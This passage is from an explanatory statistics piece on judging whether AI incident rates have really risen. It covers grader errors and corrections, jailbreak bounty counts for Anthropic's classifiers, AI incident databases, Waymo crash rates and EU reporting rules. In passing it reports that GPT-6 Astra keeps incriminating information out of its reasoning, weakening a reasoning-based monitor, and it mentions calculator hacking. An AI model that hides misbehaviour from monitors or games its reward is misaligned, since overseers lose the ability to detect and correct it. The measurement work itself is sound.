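Counts can also be overdispersed when incidents are independent, because the underlying rate changes from month to month. School holidays, news events and small changes to the product can all affect it. If the expected monthly count averages μ and has a relative standard deviation v, the variance of the observed count is

Variance = μ + v²μ²

The first term is the Poisson variance and the second is the variance of the rate. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, the count follows a negative binomial distribution:

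P(n) = Γ(n + r)/(n! Γ(r)) × (r/(r + μ))^r × (μ/(r + μ))ⁿ, with r = 1/v²

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As v approaches zero, the distribution becomes Poisson.

In the running case, with a known baseline of one expected incident, the probability of four or more incidents is 0.019 if the rate is constant. It rises to 0.024 if the rate varies by 30%, to 0.033 at 50%, and to 0.063 at 100%. So drift in the rate matters little here unless it is very large.

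Drift in the underlying rate matters far more when counts are large. It multiplies the variance by 1 + v²μ, where v is the rate's relative standard deviation and μ is the expected count, whereas the inflation from clusters depends only on their sizes. With 130 incidents against an expected 100, the simple ratio is 3.00. If the rate normally varies by 30%, the standard deviation of the count is 31.6 instead of 10, and the excess is only 0.95 standard deviations. Collecting more data in the same month would not help, because the drift affects all of it.

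Neighbouring periods also tend to resemble each other. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for how this affects a seven-day average. If the errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, the variance of the average is 2.4 times what it would be if the days were independent. A week of daily measurements then gives about as much information as three independent days.

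### Estimating overdispersion from a few months

The obvious check is to divide the variance of the monthly counts by their mean, which should give about 1 if the counts are Poisson. The running case's baseline counts (2, 2, 0, 1 and 0) have a mean and sample variance of 1, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the counts look Poisson.

Five months of counts are far too few to check reliably for overdispersion. By the usual chi-square approximation, the check shows overdispersion at the 5% level only if the sample variance is at least about 2.4 times the mean. If the true ratio were 2, the check would detect overdispersion only 31% of the time. With two years of monthly counts, it would detect it 78% of the time, but by then the developer has probably changed the model several times. Finding no evidence of overdispersion in a handful of months therefore gives little reason to trust a Poisson test.

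Logs that link incidents to users are more useful because they show episode sizes directly, and a developer can estimate D from those sizes. Drift is harder to measure. A developer could check how much the frequency of more common kinds of incident varies from month to month, but different events may affect the frequency of rare incidents.

### How much ChatGPT's rates vary under one model

Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates under a single ChatGPT model with the changes from one model to the next. The median variation within a model was larger than the median change between adjacent models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

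OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so the variation within a deployment should not all be attributed to chance or to users. The conversations also changed.

Part of the weekly variation must also be sampling noise. The published sample for GPT-5.2, about 200,000 conversations over 52 days, is about 27,000 a week. At the model's overall rates, a week would have about 72 cases of fabricated facts, 15 of harassment and just over one of unsafe self-harm advice. If those rates were constant, the worst of seven weeks would typically have about 1.4 times as many cases of fabricated facts as the best, and about twice as many of harassment. About a quarter of weeks would have no cases of unsafe self-harm advice. If the true sample was 500,000, as some of the paper's figures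 suggest, the ratio for harassment would still be about 1.6. Rates for a whole deployment are much less noisy than weekly rates, so noise may explain part of the difference between the medians.

A funnel plot would help separate noise from real variation. OpenAI used one in its GPT-5.6 card to compare simulated and real rates. The funnel shows the range that would contain 90% of the differences between two measured rates if the true rates were equal, and it widens for rare categories. For two weeks with about 15 harassment cases each, it would include rates that differ by a factor of up to about 1.8. If more than 10% of week-to-week differences fell outside the funnel, that would be evidence of real drift.

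Even a small drift would change some of the conclusions about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If each model's average rate is off by 10% because of the weeks in which OpenAI happened to sample it, the log-ratio formula from the previous section gives a lower significance for both increases. The significance of the 20% rise in fabricated facts drops from 3.9 standard deviations to 1.2, while that of calculator hacking, which roughly tripled, drops only from 5.2 to 4.4. The rise in fabricated facts looked convincing because the counts were in the hundreds and thousands, but a Poisson test is most sensitive to drift when counts are that large.

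Pinterest's experience suggests that such drift is normal. Dobi and colleagues, whose system has measured harmful content there daily for over a year, report that in many policy areas, label quality and shifts in topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does.

### What a grader's mistakes do to a rise

Let θ be the true incident rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of real incidents it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies it flags). Then

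observed rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true incident rate is 5 per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every real incident but also flags 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies. The observed rate is then 15 per 100,000, and two-thirds of the flags are wrong even though the grader is right about 99.99% of harmless replies. If the true rate rises by 50%, to 7.5, the observed rate rises by only 17%, to 17.5. To detect the rise as reliably as with a perfect grader, the developer needs to grade about 2.6 times as many replies.

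A change in the grader can raise the observed incident rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the grader correctly flags 5 incidents per 100,000 replies in both periods, but its false positives go from 10 to 15 per 100,000. The observed rate then rises by a third, from 15 to 20 per 100,000. With 700,000 replies in each period, the counts would be about 105 and 140, and the binomial p-value about 0.015. Grading more replies would make this false rise look more significant.

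Missed incidents matter less when incidents are rare. If a grader with no false positives misses the same share in both periods, the ratio of the two rates is unaffected. A difference in sensitivity between models, however, biases the ratio. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that relies on the reasoning could miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. Sensitivity would have to fall by more than half to explain the whole drop from 73 serious flags to 34. That seems unlikely, but a smaller fall could explain part of the drop.

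In the running case, one false positive among the four new incidents would be enough to raise the binomial p-value to 0.13.

### Graders do change, and they treat models differently

Developers often replace the language model that grades their conversations when a better one comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a set of test cases, but the difference on the wider pool could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each proposal. A developer therefore can't correct for a change of grader by assuming the newer one is stricter.

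They also tried to convert old scores into new ones with a single formula. This corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals, so a conversion formula can't replace regrading. The shifts could be smaller if the grader answered a simple yes-or-no question, such as whether an output is harmful, instead of scoring research proposals. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced their grader with the older o3, the ranking of 15 AI models by rate of misaligned replies barely changed, with only 5 of 105 pairs swapping places. The rates themselves could still have shifted, because doubling every rate would leave the ranking unchanged.

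As with rates from successive system cards, the remedy is to grade both periods with the same grader and the same instructions. The grader can be the new one or, if it is still available, the old one. If its answers vary between runs, grading each reply several times and taking the majority answer makes the labels more stable.

Regrading both models' replies with the same grader does not restore the diluted rise. In the example above, it would still show a rise of 17% instead of 50%. Regrading also fails if the grader wrongly flags one model's harmless replies more often than another's. On OpenAI's difficult test prompts about hate, the failure rate rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the bad score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes some replies to be wrongly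 flagged for fabricated facts, and that this may affect the two models differently. For GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI attributed some of the errors behind a worse jailbreak score to the grader. Somebody has to read the flagged replies to find mistakes like these.

### Correcting the rates

If s and f are known, we can solve the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the first example, it corrects 15 and 17.5 per 100,000 to 5 and 7.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate s and f from a set of replies that people have also labelled, and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both.

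Prediction-powered inference, an alternative, subtracts the human average from the grader's average on the labelled set, then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on the other replies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples, provided the labelled replies come from the same population as the others.

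Comparing two periods can easily break that condition. Lee and colleagues show that several corrections become biased if the true rate differs between the labelled set and the replies being measured, even when s and f stay the same. Suppose the developer labels replies only from the old period, the grader misses one incident in five, and the other numbers are as before. The table gives rates per 100,000.

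| Correction, calibrated on the old period | Old rate | New rate | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 16 | 14% |
| Old share of labels that were right | 5 | 5.6 | 11% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5 | 7 | 40% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5 | 7.5 | 50% |

The second row performs worst because it assumes that the same share of flags is correct in both periods, but that share grows when the true rate rises. Rogan–Gladen recovers the full rise only if s and f are constant, which they were not for the translation requests. A developer with human labels from each period could use either method.

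Both methods need far more human labels for rare incidents than for ordinary benchmarks. Lee and colleagues' simulations use 200 labelled examples and a grader that is wrong 10% to 30% of the time. To estimate a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000 to within 10%, a developer would need about a million labelled harmless replies. If people label only 100 harmless replies and the grader gets them all right, the small-sample adjustment in Lee and colleagues' interval sets the false-positive rate at about 980 per 100,000. That is far above the observed incident rate of 15 per 100,000, so the corrected rate would be negative, which the method would replace with zero.

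Having people check the flagged replies from both periods, without telling them which period each reply came from, takes much less work. With 200,000 replies per period, the grader in the first example flags about 30 replies before the update and 35 after it. Checking those 65 replies would leave 10 and 15 real incidents, which can go into the binomial test (p = 0.21). This removes the false positives but doesn't recover missed incidents, so the comparison still depends on the grader having similar sensitivity in both periods.

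Pinterest combines these approaches. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, as a rule of thumb. After an alert, they relabel the same sampled items and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting that the rate has changed. If the labels were wrong, they also correct the affected days. To find more real violations with the same labelling budget, they sample risky-looking items more often, which raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11, and reweight the results to account for this.

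Clusters and grading errors can affect the same count, and a bootstrap can allow for both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often reviewers of the same paper make similar points, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. A developer could resample users in the same way, but two users in the new month are too few to resample. The grader in that study also wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, and at that error rate false positives would far outnumber real cases of any rare incident.

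### Catching a changed grader during monitoring

A developer who monitors continuously may not know that the grader has changed, especially if another company runs it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items into the stream and having the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these "anchors", so if their scores change, the grader has changed.

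The method runs one test on the product's scores and another on the anchors. Both tests use the betting approach from the section on repeated checks. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or within a set interval after it, the method attributes the change to the grader. The method identified a real, unannounced version change in all 60 runs and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120. An ordinary test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

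Li's experiments used quality scores, where a new grader shifts many items a little, but a rise in false positives from 10 to 15 per 100,000 would not show up in a few hundred obviously harmless anchors. Borderline replies would probably make better anchors. Dobi and colleagues find that most false positives are close to the policy line, and in OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5, its coding monitor flagged 97.6% of clearly serious cases as serious but only 69% of borderline ones. However, hand-picked anchors can exaggerate a shift. For Gemma, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the wider pool. An anchor alarm is therefore a good reason to regrade both periods, but the size of the shift has to be measured on the regraded traffic.

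## Jailbreak tests, incident databases and crash records: counts and their exposure

When OpenAI samples its own traffic, it knows exactly how many replies it has graded. Regulators and outside researchers usually have to work with other counts, such as successful jailbreaks in a test, entries in a public incident database, or crashes of driverless cars. Jailbreak tests record the number of attempts or hours, although one attempt can be far more dangerous than another. Driverless fleets log their miles, but the public databases don't record how much the systems are used.

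### Attempts and hours

If a tester sends N prompts, at most N can succeed. When each has the same probability q of success, the count follows a binomial distribution with variance Nq(1 − q), whereas a Poisson count with the same mean has variance Nq. The difference grows with q. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. For 1,000 attempts at 4.4%, the standard deviation is 6.5 under the binomial and 6.6 under the Poisson, so either distribution works. At 86%, it is 11 under the binomial and 29 under the Poisson, so a Poisson test would miss most real changes.

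The binomial and Poisson standard deviations differ by about 5% when one attempt in ten succeeds, and by less when successes are rarer. At higher success rates, Fisher's exact test or another test for two proportions is a better way to compare two models. When exposure is measured in hours of testing, the number of jailbreaks has no fixed maximum, because a tester may find two in one hour and none in the next fifty. The Poisson distribution is the natural starting point for such counts.

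The variation also depends on whether the prompts stay the same. If prompt i succeeds with probability qᵢ, the variance for a fixed set is

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ²

This is always below the Poisson variance, Σqᵢ. The gap is small when every qᵢ is small, but it can be large when a few prompts account for most of the successes.

Suppose one prompt in a hundred succeeds half the time and the others never do. A developer sends each of 100 prompts 100 times and expects 50 successes. The table shows how much the total varies under three designs.

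| Design | Expected successes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same 100 prompts every time, one of them risky | 50 | 5 |
| 10,000 different prompts, one attempt each | 50 | 7 |
| 100 new prompts each time, 100 attempts each | 50 | 50 |

Counts from the second design are practically Poisson. In the third, a new set has a 37% chance of containing no risky prompts and so giving a total of zero, while another set might contain two and give about 100. A developer who changes the prompts between model versions and then applies a formula for independent incidents could easily mistake a difference between prompt sets for a change in the model. Using the same prompts for both versions avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to those prompts.

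### How unevenly failures are spread over prompts

Real models resemble this example more than one might expect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. For each request, they took each model's most likely answer, then drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one in 10,000 answers |
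|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many requests, the probability of a harmful answer is small but not zero, and a test with one answer per request can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until that number reached about 1,000.

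The last column is very sensitive to errors by the grader, which is itself a language model. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000, a request has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 answers. That alone would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9%, so that figure isn't a firm estimate until someone checks the flagged answers. False flags can't explain the much higher figures for the Llama models unless the grader makes far more mistakes on their answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders are fallible.

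Small changes in wording also matter. When another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 innocent paraphrases of each request, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. That paraphrase was the most extreme of 25, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but a test set's failure rate could still change after an editor tidies up the wording.

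Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues propose a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, draw k answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × p(original model gives answer i) / p(unsafe model gives answer i)

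where hᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 otherwise. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

These estimates are weighted averages, not counts, so the Poisson and binomial formulas don't apply to them. Their uncertainty depends on the weights, and a single heavily weighted answer can dominate the result. To compare two versions this way, a developer would need a standard error for each estimate, for example from a bootstrap. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

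Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the unevenness to forecast how likely the worst query is to produce a bad output when there are many more queries. They measure this probability, p, for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the larger number of queries.

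In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is precise enough to decide whether a risk needs attention before a release, but far too imprecise for the baseline in a significance test, where an error of 10% can change the result.

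A Poisson test on deployed traffic can still be valid when some queries are more likely to cause incidents than others. If each conversation is an independent draw from the same mix of queries, with one reply each, the number of incidents depends only on the average probability, as the first section explains. Problems arise when people resend the same query. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success, a user who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and anyone who learns which prompts work will use those more often. The mix of queries then changes in response to the model's failures. Jones and colleagues assume that the mix doesn't change this way, and name adaptive adversaries as a limit of their method.

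### Testers who learn

Professional jailbreak testers are meant to adapt their attacks to the safeguards they face. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from Anthropic's tests of successive safeguards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

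| Safeguard | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The second safeguard's jailbreak rate is less than half the first's, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantially greater robustness. The counts alone are weak evidence of that. If both safeguards were equally hard to break, at least 13 of the 15 jailbreaks would fall in the first safeguard's larger test 25% of the time. The simple ratio gives 1.1 standard deviations with the first safeguard as the baseline and 2.8 with the second, because the latter calculation treats a count of two as exact. Pooling the two newer safeguards gives 7 jailbreaks in 795,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first, and a p-value of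 0.08. But pooling isn't entirely fair, because the questions and bounties had changed by the third test.

The improvement may well be real. Cunningham and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why the new design closes specific loopholes, and the testers' reported hours also suggest an improvement. Four jailbreaks got past the previous generation on all eight questions, after 27 hours on average, while only one got past the second safeguard on all eight, after 100 hours.

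We can't turn those times into rates of one per 27 hours and one per 100 hours, because a rate needs the total hours, including those of everyone who found nothing. In the original test of the first classifiers, Anthropic did not automatically record the time spent by the 183 active participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the total from paid surveys as 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The upper limit is more than twice the lower one, so the exposure is uncertain even in a test that Anthropic ran itself.

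In a later summary, Anthropic says that testers in its bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, one that works across most of the forbidden questions. If that refers to the same test, the rate is about one in 4,720 hours. For the final system in the new paper, testers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence of progress, because if the two systems were equally hard to break, a single jailbreak across both tests would turn up in the longer one 74% of the time. Assuming a constant rate, zero in 1,700 hours is compatible at the 95% level with any rate up to about one in 570 hours.

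After launching Claude Fable in 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent "thousands of hours" on its safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none had yet found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The corresponding upper limit on the rate is one in about 670 hours if that means 2,000 hours, and one in 3,000 if it means 9,000. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

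All these limits assume a constant rate per hour, which is probably the least realistic assumption in this kind of test. Testers learn which approaches fail and build on those that nearly work. If the first success requires 100 hours of one person's effort, 1,700 hours of testing might produce several jailbreaks when 17 people work 100 hours each, but would produce none when 100 people work 17 hours each. Once someone succeeds, variations on the same idea may follow within minutes, which produces the clustering described in the previous section.

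Counting queries instead of hours can also mislead, because a tester with an automated tool can send thousands of nearly identical queries, which lowers the rate per query without making the safeguard stronger. The type of tester also matters. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

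To find out whether an update has weakened a safeguard, a developer could randomly assign comparable testers to the old and new versions, with the same questions, payments and time limit, and count how many succeed within the limit. Each tester would count as a single success or failure, so a binomial comparison would be valid even if each tester's chance of success rises with experience, but the developer would need far more testers than most programmes have.

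### Public databases: more reports

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases, mostly from news reports, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, gives totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

This rise is 8.5 standard deviations by the simple ratio and 5.3 by the Li–Ma formula. Both are far above any threshold a regulator might use, so the choice of formula doesn't matter here. If reports arrived independently, the rate of reports really rose.

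Whether AI became more dangerous to use depends on how much its use grew. If use grew by 55% between the two years, the number of incidents per use stayed the same. If it grew by more than about 83%, the same totals would show a statistically significant fall in incidents per use, allowing for chance in both counts. The comparison of growth in AI incidents and AI use in the first section suggests that use grew faster, but its estimate is too rough to confirm this.

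Stanford HAI's survey with the consultancy McKinsey has at least a crude denominator, the number of organisations asked. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These organisations may also have been using AI more, and their staff may have become better at recognising incidents, so the survey doesn't give a rate per use either. But a flat 8% is hard to reconcile with AI incidents becoming 55% more common everywhere.

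Entries in the database are also hard to compare, because one can represent a single forged picture or a great many victims. In early 2026, TIME cited an estimate that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The database records the episode as one incident. Another entry covers more than 8,000 people wrongly banned from the chat service Discord. The annual total therefore counts publicised episodes, and one year could have fewer entries than another but many more victims.

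### What the editors were working on

New entries in the database can describe old incidents. The February 2026 edition of the database's newsletter, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), lists 108 entries added between November and January, including one for an event in 2020. The August edition lists 148 added between May and July. Both periods are 92 days long, so the binomial test applies directly and gives p = 0.007 for a rise. The simple ratio gives 3.8 standard deviations.

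But Atherton explains that many of the later entries came from old reports and deliberate research into earlier events. Of the first 100 entries in the August list, 40 have incident dates before 2026, and 32 of those are from 2025. If the annual totals use incident dates, the total for 2025 was still growing more than six months after the year ended.

An editor's choice of where to search can create an apparent trend in incident counts. Reports of manipulated videos around an election led Atherton to search Kosovo's local press and work backwards. The August list has at least 15 entries about Kosovo, and the February list has none. For equal periods, 15 entries after none has a binomial p-value of 0.00003. A regulator who looked only at the counts might conclude that AI abuse had surged in Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurs.

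Revisions also make it hard to compare years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) notes that totals for past years keep changing and that the database probably undercounts incidents, especially where there is less media coverage. Stanford HAI adds that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

If editors have had two years to fill in one year's incidents and have only just started on a later year's, the later count will look too low. The AI Index may have avoided this problem by accident. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gave a count of 233 for 2024, and the 2026 edition repeats it, so the Index seems to compare each year's total as it stood a few months after the year ended. That gives both years similar time for late reports. The comparison still depends on editors putting in the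 same effort in both years, which nobody has measured.

### Incidents as a share of the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated list. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system receives clusters of news articles about AI and uses language models to classify each as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. About ten of the roughly 1,000 AI-related news events each day qualify, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

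Because such a small share qualifies, the total depends heavily on the classifier. If its false-positive rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add about one false incident a day to the ten. The OECD replaced its classification method with language models in November 2024 and is relabelling earlier events the same way. Until it finishes, comparing counts from before and after the change mixes the two methods. The system also adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count a later article about an old incident as a new incident.

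Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly total reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. If that average covers August to January, the five earlier months averaged about 304. Comparing January with those months follows the same design as the running case, with much larger counts. The simple ratio gives 7.5 standard deviations and the Li–Ma formula 6.4. Both formulas assume independent incidents, but news coverage comes in waves, and in January journalists and governments were occupied with Grok's images. With counts in the hundreds, a modest monthly drift in news coverage is enough to make such figures meaningless.

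The most useful feature of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is that it can show incidents as a percentage of all AI-related news events. In September 2026, the OECD reported on the monitor's front page that this share had fallen, even though incidents seemed to be getting more attention. In a conference presentation, it described the share as stable while the total was rising. The two descriptions may cover different periods, but neither supports the idea that incidents are a growing share of AI news.

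Dividing by the volume of AI news partly corrects for press attention but doesn't measure exposure. A boom in AI stocks could double the number of AI stories and halve the proportion about incidents without making any product safer. If journalists lost interest in product launches, that proportion would rise. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly uses proportions for a narrower purpose, to track how attention shifts between 14 themes such as child safety and cyberattacks.

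These databases can show what kinds of harm occur and which ones the press notices. For a developer who wants to know whether its own model's incident rate has risen, they are mainly a source of leads. If they list an unfamiliar type of incident, the developer has reason to search for it in its own logs, where the number of conversations is known.

### Driverless cars: a count with real exposure

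Crash data for driverless taxis come much closer to the astronomer's situation, because the company knows how far its cars have driven and US rules require it to report crashes. The baseline is still difficult, since the usual question is whether the cars crash less than human drivers would have on the same roads.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash data to human benchmarks at 7.1 million miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's own researchers led the study. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 2.80. Over 7.1 million miles, these rates imply about four such crashes for Waymo and 20 for human drivers.

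For a fall, the simple ratio errs in the opposite direction. It gives (20 − 4)/√20 = 3.6 standard deviations, while the exact Poisson probability of four or fewer is 0.000017, or 4.1 standard deviations. The Poisson distribution has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so large chance falls are rarer than the normal curve implies. A company that used the simple ratio would report a p-value ten times too large and so understate the evidence for its own safety. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 49% to 95%.

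Human crash records contain so many crashes that chance variation in the benchmark matters much less than its accuracy. The US road-safety regulator estimates that drivers never report about a third of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor crashes, so researchers have to decide how much to add to the human figure. City streets also have more crashes per mile than motorways, which the taxis mostly avoided at the time. If the right benchmark were a third lower, 13.3 crashes instead of 20, the probability of four or fewer would be 0.003. The result would still be significant, but its p-value would be more than 150 times as large. No formula for comparing two counts allows for this kind of error.

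A larger study by the same group, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (2025), covers driving up to January 2025. It matches the human benchmark to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and locations, and divides crashes into 11 types. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, it found 96% fewer crashes with reported injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). It found no statistically significant increase in any crash type.

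That last finding is weaker than the others because some of the 11 types are rare, and a rare type could have become considerably more common without the study detecting it. But the gap between human and Waymo rates at intersections is too large to be an artefact of testing 11 categories.

### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Fatal crashes matter most and are much harder to assess. In 2023, the United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.7 deaths on average, with a 49% chance of none. Zero deaths over that distance would therefore be almost no evidence that a fleet is less deadly than human drivers.

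Showing that the fleet was deadlier would be almost as hard. With 0.7 deaths expected at the human rate, and each death counted as a separate event, it would take at least three deaths for an exact Poisson test to be significant at the 5% level. A fleet with twice the human death rate would have that many deaths in 56.7 million miles only 17% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distances needed. If M miles pass without a death, the rate is below r with 95% confidence when e^(−rM) is at most 0.05, so

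M = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

With r = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US figure they used, M is 275 million miles. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

These figures assume that the cars stay the same, but companies update the software regularly, and testing for a rise since the latest update means restarting the count. At 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, the running case's baseline of one expected incident takes 1.7 million miles, which a large fleet can cover quickly. One expected death at the average human rate takes about 80 million miles, and the company may have released several more versions by then.

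Researchers therefore use more frequent events, such as airbag deployments or minor collisions, as substitutes for deaths. This works if an update changes minor and fatal crash rates by similar proportions, but it might not. A car that brakes more cautiously could have fewer serious crashes but be hit from behind more often in minor ones, and a test on all crashes would then indicate that safety had got worse. An AI developer who tracks rude answers because dangerous ones are too rare to count faces the same problem.

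### Legal duties to report a rise

EU law already requires some companies to test for a rise in incidents. Under Article 88 of the medical device regulation (Regulation 2017/745), manufacturers must report "any statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. They must report serious incidents individually under Article 87. An AI system that reads X-rays can fall under these rules if the manufacturer sells it as a medical device, but a general chatbot normally does not.

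A statistically significant increase triggers a report only if it could also significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and has led or could lead to unacceptable risks to health or safety. These further conditions exclude trivial rises in very large counts.

Article 88 doesn't name a test, a significance level or a minimum count. It requires the manufacturer to specify the method and the observation period in its post-market surveillance plan. This prevents the worst cases of choosing an observation period to fit the data, provided the manufacturer writes the plan before looking at the data and doesn't keep revising it. But two manufacturers with identical counts could have different legal duties if their plans specify different tests. With a one-sided cutoff of 2.5%, the running case would count as a significant increase under the exact Poisson test but not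 under the Li–Ma formula.

Article 88 also uses an unusual baseline, the "foreseeable frequency" of incidents that the manufacturer gives in its own technical documentation. The formula can therefore treat b as a fixed number even if the evidence behind it is thin. The manufacturer has a reason to declare a high frequency. If it declares two incidents a month instead of one, four in a month requires no report, because the probability of four or more is 0.14. A regulator reviewing the plan should probably spend more time on where that frequency came from than on the choice of test.

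Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report individual serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report them. Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after release. None of these articles requires providers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents, and none names a statistical test. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also requires developers to report individual critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

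Reporting incidents individually makes sense for severe harms, because nobody should wait for a third catastrophe to make an increase significant at the 5% level. But it can miss an increase in less severe harms. A model could give dangerous medical advice twice as often after an update without any single conversation meeting the legal definition of a serious incident. And if regulators receive only a list of incidents, without the number of conversations, they can't calculate a rate. To check a developer's claim that nothing has changed, a regulator would need the incident counts and exposures before and after the update, the definition of an incident, and the date the developer chose the test.
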